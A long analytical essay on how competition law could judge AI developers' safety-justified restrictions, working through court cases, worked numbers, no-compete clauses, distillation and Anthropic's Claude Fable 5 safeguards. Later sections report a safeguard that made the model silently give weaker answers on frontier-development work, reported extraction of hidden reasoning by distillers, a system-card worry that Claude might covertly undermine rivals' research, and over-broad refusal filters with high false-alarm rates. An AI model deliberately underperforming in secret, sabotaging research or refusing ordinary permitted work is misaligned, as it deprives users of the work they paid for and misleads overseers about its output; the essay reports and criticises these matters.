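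The chiropractors' economist used income figures to look for harm. Chiropractors had earned less than podiatrists and optometrists, who also practise under limited licences, and chiropractors' incomes jumped between 1978 and 1980 as the AMA relaxed its boycott. Neither comparison is conclusive, since other things could have changed in those years. An analyst could still do the same for AI by comparing small developers that lost access to a model with similar ones that never used it, before and after access ended.

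In the invented example, Larch's block on a coding model raised the market price from $100 to $112. Larch fails at this step, so its safety reason matters.

### Step 2: Whether courts will hear the reason

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to quote a price before a client had chosen an engineer. When the US government sued in 1972, the society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work that would endanger the public. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that he did not have to.

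The justices accepted that price competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But they held that the only question under the rule of reason is whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so a defendant can't argue that competition itself is unreasonable. They called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. Industries that want an exception have to ask Congress, which has granted several, including for farm cooperatives and insurance.

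The decision does not reject every safety justification. A single engineer who refuses to quote before understanding the job breaks no law. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety that had no anti-competitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. The society could also ask the trial court to permit a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

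The strength of a safety justification depends on whether the danger comes from the product or from competition. A developer that withholds instructions for making a pathogen is worried about its product, while one that argues that everyone will become careless if its rivals catch up is worried about competition. *Professional Engineers* largely rules out the second justification, at least where developers have made an agreement. Anthropic's concern about helping less careful companies catch up is closer to a worry about competition. That concern may well be correct, but the engineers' argument may have been correct too, and the Court still rejected it.

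US authorities differ on which reasons justify a firm acting alone in refusing to deal with a competitor. *Refusals to Deal* quotes a footnote from the Supreme Court's 1992 *Kodak* decision, which says the right to refuse exists "only if there are legitimate competitive reasons for the refusal". It adds that the Court's view of *Aspen Skiing*, on which the footnote relied, changed radically in *Trinko*. Under either view, a product that works badly or exposes its maker to lawsuits is a conventional business reason, but a risk to strangers that costs the company nothing is much harder to count as one.

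A developer should be able to state the risk in a sentence or two, including who would be hurt, how, and what use of the model would lead to it. "Advanced AI is dangerous" is too vague to test, because it would justify any restriction equally well.

### Europe's public-interest exception

EU courts have been more willing to consider such reasons. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar rule that prevented lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the Court found no breach of the ban on anti-competitive agreements because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law, including lawyers' independence and duty of secrecy. The Court extended this reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers, suspended after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, challenged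 the anti-doping rules and lost.

Together, the two cases require a legitimate aim and a restriction that is inherent in pursuing it and goes no further than necessary. The aim doesn't have to be economic. An agreement among AI developers to withhold a dangerous capability might seem to qualify easily.

The Court narrowed the public-interest exception in December 2023, in three sports cases decided on the same day. It held that the exception does not cover an agreement whose object is to restrict competition, or conduct that by its nature abuses a dominant position. One case concerned the International Skating Union, which had threatened skaters with severe bans if they competed in events it had not authorised. Another concerned the power of football's governing bodies to block the proposed European Super League. In January 2024 the Court applied the same limit to minimum fees set by the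 Bulgarian bar.

Parties to such an agreement can still seek an exemption under Article 101(3). They must show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield, writing before the Court narrowed the exception, suggested that AI companies either design their cooperation to fall outside the basic prohibition in Article 101(1) or rely on this exemption. The exemption may now be the only way to justify an agreement to limit output or turn away a class of customers. The bar and the Olympic movement also had an established role in setting rules for others, and three AI developers with a shared document would find it hard to claim such a role.

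### Step 3: Whether the reason is real

Kodak made photocopiers and microfilm equipment. According to FindLaw's *Eastman Kodak Co. v. ITS*, Kodak sold spare parts to anyone until independent repairers began to compete successfully with its service business. It then restricted access to the parts. Eighteen repairers sued in 1987, according to *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (2012), and some equipment owners who preferred the independents had to go back to Kodak for service.

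Kodak said it restricted independent repairers to protect the quality of repairs, because customers would blame its machines for the repairers' mistakes. In 1992 the Supreme Court refused to end the case without a trial. There was evidence that the independent repairers did good work. Kodak also let customers repair their own machines, which was hard to reconcile with its stated reason, because customers could just as easily botch a repair and blame Kodak.

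Judges can disagree about such evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in its brief in the case that most of the appeals panel thought the repairers had enough evidence against Kodak's business reasons to go to trial, while Judge Wallace found the evidence for those reasons "extensive and undisputed". A company may also defend a decision with a good reason that it discovered years later, and that therefore could not have motivated the decision. After the trial, Kodak defended its policy partly on the basis of its patents, but its own parts manager had testified that patents did not cross his mind when the policy began.

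The best-known European case involves Hilti, a maker of nail guns. Hilti had 70 to 80% of the market for nails that fitted its guns, and it tied sales of the explosive cartridges to purchases of its own nails, which made it hard for two smaller firms to sell theirs. It argued that the rival nails were unsafe and produced technical reports on their defects. In 1991 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected this defence. Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. Hilti said a complaint would have hurt its rivals more than the tying did. The court replied that a ban would have been lawful if the authorities had agreed with Hilti, and that Hilti would have found it difficult to keep making the allegation if they had not.

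The European Commission, which had fined Hilti, also pointed out that Hilti had never written to the rival makers about safety or given its customers the warnings that its own legal expert thought it owed them. Hilti had also told its salesmen not to put criticism of the rival nails in writing, though a company that fears an accident normally wants a record of its warnings.

The court held that a dominant firm should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous, whether or not it is right about them. This strict rule is most persuasive where a competent authority exists. There may be no public body with the power to ban the use an AI developer fears, so the developer's failure to obtain a ban proves less than Hilti's did. It can still report the danger to a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, warn its customers, publish what evidence it can, and show the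 rest to an outside evaluator. If it does none of these things, there is reason to doubt how worried it is.

Equal application is often the easiest evidence to check. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Professional Engineers* that the society had allowed competitive bids for some kinds of work at home and, until 1968, for foreign projects where local law or practice required them. If competitive bidding makes buildings less safe, it does so abroad too. Similarly, if Larch's own engineers kept using the coding model to write training software after Larch had blocked everyone else from doing so, Larch would need to explain why. Its engineers might know how to catch the faults, but that knowledge, or a tool built from it, might also protect the customers.

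Introducing a restriction a week after a rival's successful launch is weak evidence of an anticompetitive motive, because AI launches are so frequent that almost any date will fall near one. A better test is whether the decision followed an event that should have prompted a safety measure, such as a test result or an incident. Internal documents can show this directly, along with what staff feared at the time and whether anyone calculated the effect on competitors.

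### Step 4: Less restrictive alternatives

Checking whether a restriction fits a danger means comparing the uses the developer has blocked with the uses that cause the danger. If only one of ten blocked uses is dangerous, blocking the other nine needs a separate reason. A restriction can also block too little. If the dangerous use is still available through another product, or to the developer's favoured customers, the restriction harms competition without removing much risk.

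The alternatives depend on the danger. A developer might warn users, check their identity, monitor what they do, delay access until it has finished its tests, or require an audit. It should be able to say which of these it tried and what happened. An outside reviewer who can run the same trials is particularly useful at this step, because a developer can easily call a measure unworkable without ever having built it.

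U.S. and EU law differ on who must prove whether a less restrictive measure would work. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Ohio v. American Express*, the challenger in an ordinary rule-of-reason case must show that a less harmful measure would achieve the same benefit. Under Article 101(3) of the EU's Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the companies must show that their restriction is indispensable. This difference can decide a case when nobody has tested the alternatives, which is common with a new technology.

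### The patient care defence

The AMA case offers the closest model for AI, because the court allowed a group of competitors to defend a boycott on grounds other than competition. The Northern District of Illinois' *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n* (1987), the trial decision, sets out the defence that the appeals court had created four years earlier. Once the chiropractors had shown harm to competition, the doctors could escape liability by proving four things:

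1. They were genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of their patients.
2. The concern was objectively reasonable.
3. It was the dominant motive for the boycott.
4. They could not have met the concern adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

The AMA passed the first and third. The trial judge had doubts about its sincerity, but the AMA had also attacked other treatments it considered unscientific, including a supposed cancer cure called Krebiozen. She found that concern for patients was the dominant motive, despite evidence of economic motives. One memo described the goal as containing and ultimately eliminating chiropractic, and suggested that the AMA had done some things to weaken the argument that its campaign was merely about money.

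The AMA lost on the other two elements. Its committee on quackery had material supporting its belief that all chiropractic was unscientific, but it also had evidence that chiropractors treated some problems, such as back injuries, better than doctors did. The committee's members did not have open minds. The Seventh Circuit noted that at some point during the long boycott, the concern had stopped being reasonable enough to justify shunning a whole profession. On the fourth element, the AMA offered no evidence that it had considered public education or any other measure short of a nationwide boycott.

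Sincerity was not enough to justify the AMA's conduct, even though the court believed the AMA was sincere. A justification can also stop being valid, so AI developers need to review a restriction that made sense for one model when the evidence changes. The judges examined what the AMA knew, how it had treated contrary evidence and what else it could have done, without deciding whether chiropractic worked. A judge could examine an AI developer's conduct in the same way without first settling whether advanced AI threatens humanity.

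The model has serious limits, however. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that later Supreme Court decisions might cast doubt on the defence, but it did not settle the matter because the AMA had lost anyway. The defence also covers only doctors' concern for their own patients. The appeals court threw out an earlier jury verdict for the AMA partly because the jury had been free to consider a general concern for the public interest. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer's concern for its own users, but the people developers say they worry about most, such as the victims of an engineered pandemic, are mostly not customers of any party to the case.

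### Step 5: Balancing

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals decision on the company's efforts to protect its Windows monopoly, set the usual order of proof under section 2. The challenger first shows harm to competition. The company then offers a justification that is not a pretext. The challenger can rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. In some circumstances Windows opened Microsoft's own browser even when the user had chosen another, and Microsoft gave technical reasons for this. The government did not rebut them, so Microsoft was not held liable for that practice. It was held liable for several others that it had defended with only general claims.

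Courts rarely reach the step of weighing harm against benefit. In a 2009 survey of rule-of-reason decisions, the law professor Michael Carrier found that US courts had decided 97% of the cases on the ground that the challenger failed to show harm, and had balanced harm against benefit in about 2%. So judges have little practice at weighing even ordinary business benefits. When they do, they compare one effect on competition with another, such as a higher price against a better product.

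The main objection to using competition law at all is that someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack is neither a buyer nor a seller, so a court applying *Microsoft* has no way to count the death. A judge could apply the law correctly, find that a restriction harms competition, refuse to consider its safety benefit, and lift it just before it was needed. Hua and Belfield believe that extreme risks can justify agreements under which companies would give up large profits or even stop competing.

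The standard reply, which the engineers got, is that such arguments belong in the legislature. Unlike a court, which hears two sides argue over one restriction, a legislature can hear from people outside the market, attach conditions to an exemption and repeal it if companies abuse it. Felstead, too, wants new legislation and official guidance, including safe harbours for responsible collaboration, and does not expect courts to invent a defence. The comparison with cars and drugs partly supports this reply, because lawmakers built safety regulation for both industries without suspending competition. But they learned from accidents, and some AI dangers may not allow a second attempt. A model can also become obsolete in less time than it takes to pass a bill.

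Competition authorities do have some way to count benefits to outsiders. In its CECED decision of 1999, the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient machines. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The Commission could make that estimate because it knew roughly how much electricity a washing machine uses. For an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, estimating the benefit is much harder than fitting it into a legal category.

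The reply seems right about who should decide how much competition to give up for a given reduction in risk. In the meantime, courts can still check whether a company's fear of catastrophe was real, and whether a milder measure would have been adequate, without putting a value on the catastrophe. Legislation is necessary mainly at step 2, where *Professional Engineers* excludes any argument that a race between companies is the danger, and at step 5.

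### What the numbers can and cannot settle

Suppose a restriction lowers the yearly chance of some harm from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the harm would cost *L*, and the damage to competition costs *C* a year. If we count only expected losses, the restriction is worthwhile when (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* exceeds *C*. The figures below are invented.

| | Ordinary harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $100 million | $10 trillion |
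| Yearly chance without the restriction | 50% | 10 in 100,000 |
| Yearly chance with the restriction | 20% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Expected yearly benefit | $30 million | $500 million |
| Yearly cost to competition | $200 million | $200 million |
| Worthwhile? | No | Yes |

In the first column, the restriction prevents an accident about every three years but isn't worth its cost. In the second, it prevents one catastrophe in 20,000 years on average and is worth more than twice its cost. Intuition is of little help here, and a judge would make an expensive mistake by dismissing the second danger as far-fetched.

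The catastrophe result is also sensitive to small changes in the estimated risk reduction. The break-even point is *C*/*L*, a reduction of 2 in 100,000. If the restriction reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 instead of 5, the benefit falls to $100 million, which is less than the cost. The difference between those two reductions is too small ever to measure from accident records. A restriction may also create risk, for example by keeping out independent researchers who would have found flaws in the model. If this adds 4 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe, a reduction of 5 in 100,000 shrinks to 1 in 100,000.

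Estimates of the danger differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. The formula, however, requires the change in risk due to a single company's restriction, which neither figure measures. Even the direction of that change may be uncertain, since Anthropic itself admits that faster AI development might raise or lower risk overall.

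Very large losses create another problem, because a developer could defend almost any restriction by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. With *L* at $10 trillion, a claimed reduction in danger of 1 in 1,000 would justify $10 billion a year of damage to competition. The test can address this by comparing the restriction with the best alternative instead of with doing nothing. Suppose that monitoring users would reduce the danger by 4.5 in 100,000 and do only $20 million a year of damage to competition. The full restriction would reduce the danger by another 0.5 in 100,000, which is worth $50 million, but would do another $180 million of damage. Monitoring is the better choice, even though the restriction passed when compared with doing nothing.

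If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the extra risk reduction of 0.5 in 100,000 is worth $500 million, and the full restriction is the better choice. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on how much worse than $10 trillion the catastrophe would be, and on whether monitoring would miss a tenth of the danger that the restriction removes. A developer can investigate the second question by having people try to evade the monitoring.

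## Judging limits on using a model to build rival models

Developers usually use contracts to stop customers from building rival models. In December 2024, PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in court* listed OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies whose terms typically bar customers from creating competing models. Anthropic has a similar clause. In June 2026 it described such terms as standard across the industry, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

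### How broad the clauses are

Developers word these limits differently. In 2024 OpenAI barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google barred them from using its developer services to do so. Meta, which gave its Llama models away, at first forbade people to use them to improve any other language model. In July 2024 it began allowing this if the new model's name started with "Llama".

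Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, "including to develop or train any" AI or machine learning model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that quotes the clause, calls it absurdly broad. The word "including" can be read two ways. The clause may cover only AI models that compete with Anthropic's products, or it may treat all model training as competition. Under the second reading, a hospital that used Claude to help train a small model for sorting X-rays would break the terms.

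Even on the first reading, the clause covers more each time Anthropic launches a product, because the scope of a no-compete clause depends on what the supplier sells. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, gives the example of Harvey and Legora, which sell software to lawyers. Both build on Claude, and both now compete with the legal features of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general work assistant. Neither is an AI lab, so fear of dangerous models can't be the reason for restricting them. A clause with a safety purpose would name the dangerous activity and its scale, for example training a general-purpose model with more than a stated amount of computing power.

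### Whether courts would enforce them

Customers regularly break these clauses, but Henderson and Lemley (2025) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had only suspended some accounts and had never sought damages or an injunction.

The two law scholars doubt that a developer would win in court. Copyright protects the work of human authors, and a model's parameters and outputs largely fall outside it, so a developer may own nothing it could license. It could still sue for breach of contract under state law. But US copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright under another name, and a claim that someone broke a promise not to copy text that nobody owns comes close to that. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a customer publishes ten thousand of Claude's answers and another company trains a model on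 them, that company hasn't broken any promise to Anthropic.

Henderson and Lemley expect no-compete clauses to be even harder to enforce in court than clauses against misuse, such as bans on spreading disinformation. They would prefer that statutes, rather than companies, separate good uses of AI from bad ones, though they accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse.

An unenforceable clause can still deter a cautious customer, and Henderson and Lemley worry about its effect on good-faith research. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such clauses are also flawed as a safety measure, because a developer working through false accounts will ignore them while a university with a legal department will obey.

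### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese developers

A no-compete clause covers two quite different activities. A customer can use a model to write the software that trains another model, or can train another model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation.

In the textbook form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Training adjusts the student to minimise

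−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w* and *q*(*w*) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A paying customer normally sees only the words that the teacher chose, so it collects many prompts and answers and trains the student to make those answers likely. This gives the student less information per answer, but answers are cheap. At the launch price that Anthropic set for Claude Fable 5, a million prompts of 500 tokens with answers of 2,000 tokens would cost $105,000.

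Developers have a commercial reason to object to distillation, because fewer investors will pay to train the next frontier model if a rival can copy part of it for the price of one engineer. They also have a separate safety reason. Whoever distils a model chooses which answers to copy and can leave out every refusal, so the student model may gain the abilities without the restraint. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic warned that distillation could spread near-frontier capabilities and that others could release them without appropriate safeguards.

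In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was not fully persuaded. He wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had disclosed too few facts and had not explained why it couldn't prevent the copying.

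Lambert guesses that the Chinese developers trick Claude into revealing its reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers, because reasoning is especially useful for training. He suspects that fully preventing this would make the models less intelligent. If the Chinese developers were only paying for ordinary answers, he would have little sympathy for companies that want governments to act against them.

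We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the accused companies' models improved, since that depends on what the companies did with the answers. But Lambert's distinction is useful in choosing a response. A developer can object to false accounts and to the extraction of hidden reasoning, whoever is responsible, and can act against both with identity checks and a narrow filter. Anthropic now has a filter category for requests to reproduce the model's reasoning. These measures don't require a ban on every customer who trains models.

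### The charge of hypocrisy

Developers trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in developers calling that fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same (quoted in SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson’s “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use”*, 2025).

Anthropic can partly distinguish its own data collection from distillation. According to its system card, its web crawler follows the standard instructions sites use to refuse collection and doesn't enter pages that require a password. A distiller, by contrast, has opened an account and accepted the terms. But websites have terms too. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, which is much the same complaint Anthropic makes against distillers.

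The charge of hypocrisy damages the commercial argument, because a company that learned from others without permission is in a weak position to call the practice theft. It doesn't affect the safety argument, because a distilled model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous whether or not the original developer behaved badly.

### Cutting off a rival's supply

A developer can refuse to serve a customer without going to court. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding-tool maker Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to the company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. After the OpenAI deal collapsed, Cognition, another maker of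 coding tools, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the supply.

Kaplan gave a commercial reason for Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf. Between June and July, Windsurf's expected owner changed, but the danger its product posed did not. The cut-off was probably lawful, since Windsurf could buy models elsewhere and a shortage of capacity is an ordinary business reason. But it shows that Anthropic will refuse to supply a rival even when it has no safety concern, so it may well have a commercial motive too when it later restricts rivals and cites safety.

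In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tool. It said OpenAI could still have access to compare models and run safety evaluations. Anthropic could therefore separate testing a model from using it to build a competitor, at least for one known customer.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Closing an account works only if the developer knows who is behind it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had limits built into the service itself. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screened each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one detected such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

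Anthropic handled a fourth area, frontier model development, differently. According to the original text of the system card, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reproduces, Fable 5 would still answer requests aimed at such development, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The card's examples were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design.

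According to the card, Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt before the model processed it, by applying a small amount of extra training that changes only a few parameters, or by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

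Anthropic repeated the reason from its risk report, that Claude might speed up developers with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. It added that recent models could accelerate their own development. It wrote that enforcing its terms with software "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is a sound answer to the weakness of contracts, which mainly restrain honest developers.

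Anthropic didn't mention the fourth area in its launch post. It introduced a list with the words "the following are the areas covered by the classifiers", named the three visible ones and promised to tell users whenever a weaker model answered. A customer who read only that post would have concluded that Anthropic disclosed every limit. Anthropic can't have left out the fourth area to keep the method secret, because it described the method in the 319-page system card it published at the same time, where anyone trying to evade the limit would have read it.

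### The reaction and the reversal

Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He called the limit anti-science and considered a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". He accepted the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity as consistent, if frustrating. Because Anthropic treated AI research differently, he suspected that it was protecting its market position, and he asked why it hadn't simply used a classifier there too.

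Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected to the policy's effect on medical research, since researchers who study cancer or Alzheimer's disease also develop AI models. Goldman reported that Neyshabur thought concentrating these capabilities would slow science and do humanity more harm than good. Dean Ball, who had warned that the episode would help people dismiss AI safety as a cover for monopoly, called the policy "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

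Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic had kept for itself a use of its model that it denied to others. He proposed a rule that would bar only the leading lab from using its best model for frontier work. In posts that Willison reproduced, he added that he did not want to slow AI down and was only pointing out what a company with that aim should do. Contrary to his claim, the frontier could still advance under this rule, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The ban would then pass to that rival. However, his rule would spread the gains among several companies instead of keeping them in one, as Anthropic's did.

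Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said, and apologised. It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas, and give developers who connect to Claude directly a reason for each refusal.

Willison (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation for first hiding the safeguard in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that the visible version might wrongly catch more people. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusal entirely.

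AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took a more favourable view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought that Anthropic had legitimate, if partly competitive, reasons for not wanting others to use Fable to develop frontier models, and that its serious mistake was the secrecy.

### How the safeguard works now

Later in June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. It restored access after the US government lifted export controls on the model on 30 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

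The visible form of the limit on AI development remains in place. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips as current examples. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so it may react to something the user never typed. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and can report a mistake. Software developers who connect directly get a refusal unless they have set up a second model to take over.

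According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers pay for a request even if the AI development filter stops it before the model produces any output. The same rule applies to biology but not to cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and only in categories where it has measured "low volumes of false positives". At Fable 5's launch price, a refused request containing 50,000 tokens of code would cost only 50 cents.

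### Why a rarely used filter can be mostly wrong

A filter can produce few false positives and still be wrong about most of the people it stops. mkotlikov made this point about the 0.03% estimate, which measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 0.03% flag rate. Suppose customers send 10 million requests and the filter flags 3,000 of them. Suppose also that only 100 of the requests concern frontier development, and that the filter catches 90 of those.

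| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other work | 2,910 | 9,996,990 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 9,997,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter wrongly flags only 0.03% of innocent requests, but 2,910 of the 3,000 requests it flags, or 97%, are false alarms. To reduce false alarms to half of all flags, it could wrongly flag no more than 90 of the nearly 10 million innocent requests, or about one in 111,000.

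The result depends on how rare the forbidden activity is. If 2,000 of the 10 million requests concerned frontier development and the filter again caught 90%, it would catch 1,800, and 40% of the 3,000 flags would be false alarms. Only Anthropic has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth. It says the affected traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which is some evidence in its favour, because random mistakes would be spread across many more customers. But the mistakes may not be random. A university group that studies how models learn writes training code every day, and a filter that confuses this work with frontier development will flag the group repeatedly.

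A hidden filter makes such errors much harder to correct. When Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the biology filter visibly sent the question to the weaker model, and by the next day the fault was gone. A researcher who got slightly worse training code because of a hidden filter would have blamed the difficulty of her task, or herself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic would have lost the reports it needs to improve the filter and much of the incentive to do so.

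### The Fable 5 safeguards under the five questions

An antitrust claim against Anthropic would probably have failed in a US court at the first step, showing harm to competition. Anthropic acted alone, and its estimated 40% share of business spending is less than courts usually require for monopoly power. But if the market is defined as models good enough to help with frontier research, Fable 5 had a substantial lead. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a set of difficult programming tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 29.3% for Fable 5, 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, the model underlying Fable 5 made the code about 70 times faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster. The three models scored within two points of each other on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding test. A start-up that Anthropic turned away would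 therefore have lost a good deal of performance on the hardest work but little on other work.

The hidden version did a kind of harm that the visible one doesn't, because customers couldn't tell a weakened answer from a hard problem. A firm without market power normally risks losing customers when its product gets worse. Concealment let Anthropic lower quality and keep the affected customers, who mkotlikov noted were paying full price. It could do this, as a firm with market power can, despite its modest market share.

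On the second question, the kind of danger, Anthropic has offered several reasons, some stronger than others. Fear of speeding up less careful developers is largely a fear of competition itself, which US courts reject as a defence, at least for agreements. After the backlash, a spokesperson gave a more specific reason, that foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their own chips, eroding an advantage held by the US and its allies. This reason fits the limits on chip design and on code for non-standard chips, but it doesn't explain why an American university should lose help with distributed training.

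In the system card, Anthropic gives another reason, which critics mostly passed over. Claude might have hidden faults that lead it to undermine research at another developer, where Anthropic can't monitor it well. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but that the safeguard helps by giving rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. A defect is a conventional reason not to sell a product, but a warning would let the rival decide. The hidden safeguard also exposed customers to much the same danger, because the model quietly did their research badly.

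The evidence on motive is mixed. Anthropic wrote about the risk of accelerating other developers in February, four months before the release. It also tested early prototypes of the safeguards, dealt with the reasoning failures some of them caused, and wrote internal documents about them, which an investigator could examine. But a heading in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's documentation explains its cybersecurity and biology refusals by the harm a request could enable, but it explains refusals of AI development by saying that its commercial terms restrict help with competing models, without mentioning any danger.

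Howard's point about equal treatment is harder for Anthropic to answer. If the worry is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use of Fable 5 adds to that pace, and the company had announced no limit on that use until November. If the worry is developers with weaker safeguards, the exemption makes sense only where Anthropic's safeguards are stronger, and a rival with equally good safeguards should also be exempt, but the filter doesn't make that distinction. Mixed motives seem more likely than pretext, because the fear was on record early and the restriction also suited Anthropic's business.

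The hidden version clearly fails the test of alternatives, because Anthropic was already using a visible one for three other dangers and adopted the same method for AI development the day after the launch. The best argument for secrecy is that some automated attacks try thousands of slightly different prompts and learn from each refusal, and a hidden safeguard denies them that signal. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not then hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where evasion seems more dangerous. One good reason would be that a security engineer who received a deliberately weak answer might believe a faulty system was safe. The same could happen to someone testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour.

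Safety researchers had particular cause for concern because much of their work involves training models and is hard for a filter to distinguish from frontier development. The essay's author spoke to many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether the hidden safeguard would affect them, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. The visible safeguard removes that doubt but still gives them the weaker model when it flags their work.

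A milder version of the visible safeguard would give vetted AI researchers access, as Anthropic already does or plans to do in other fields. Security professionals can apply for verification to use Opus models for defensive work, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* commits the company to trusted access for professional biologists. Anthropic's help page mentions no equivalent for AI researchers, only a feedback button. Vetting would take staff and some applicants would lie, but the same is true in biology, where a mistake could kill more people.

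On the last question, balance, the benefit depends on which developers the limit slows down. OpenAI and Google can use their own strongest models to write training software, so a limit on Fable 5 slows them relatively little. It most slows developers with no comparable model, which include Chinese companies as well as start-ups, universities and makers of open-weight models. Flagged users still get Opus 4.8, so they lose only Fable 5's advantage over that model. Anthropic has published no estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the risk from faster AI development. If it let an outside evaluator inspect a sample of the flagged requests, it could at least find out how many came from the developers it fears.

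## Judging limits on access and on independent research

Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 limit what customers can do with a model that anyone can buy. A developer can also withhold a model from nearly everyone, and must then decide who may use it and who may study it. These decisions require different rules. A bank may need a hacking model for years to test its own systems, while a researcher checking whether the model is as dangerous as its developer says may need only a week with it and the freedom to publish.

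### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

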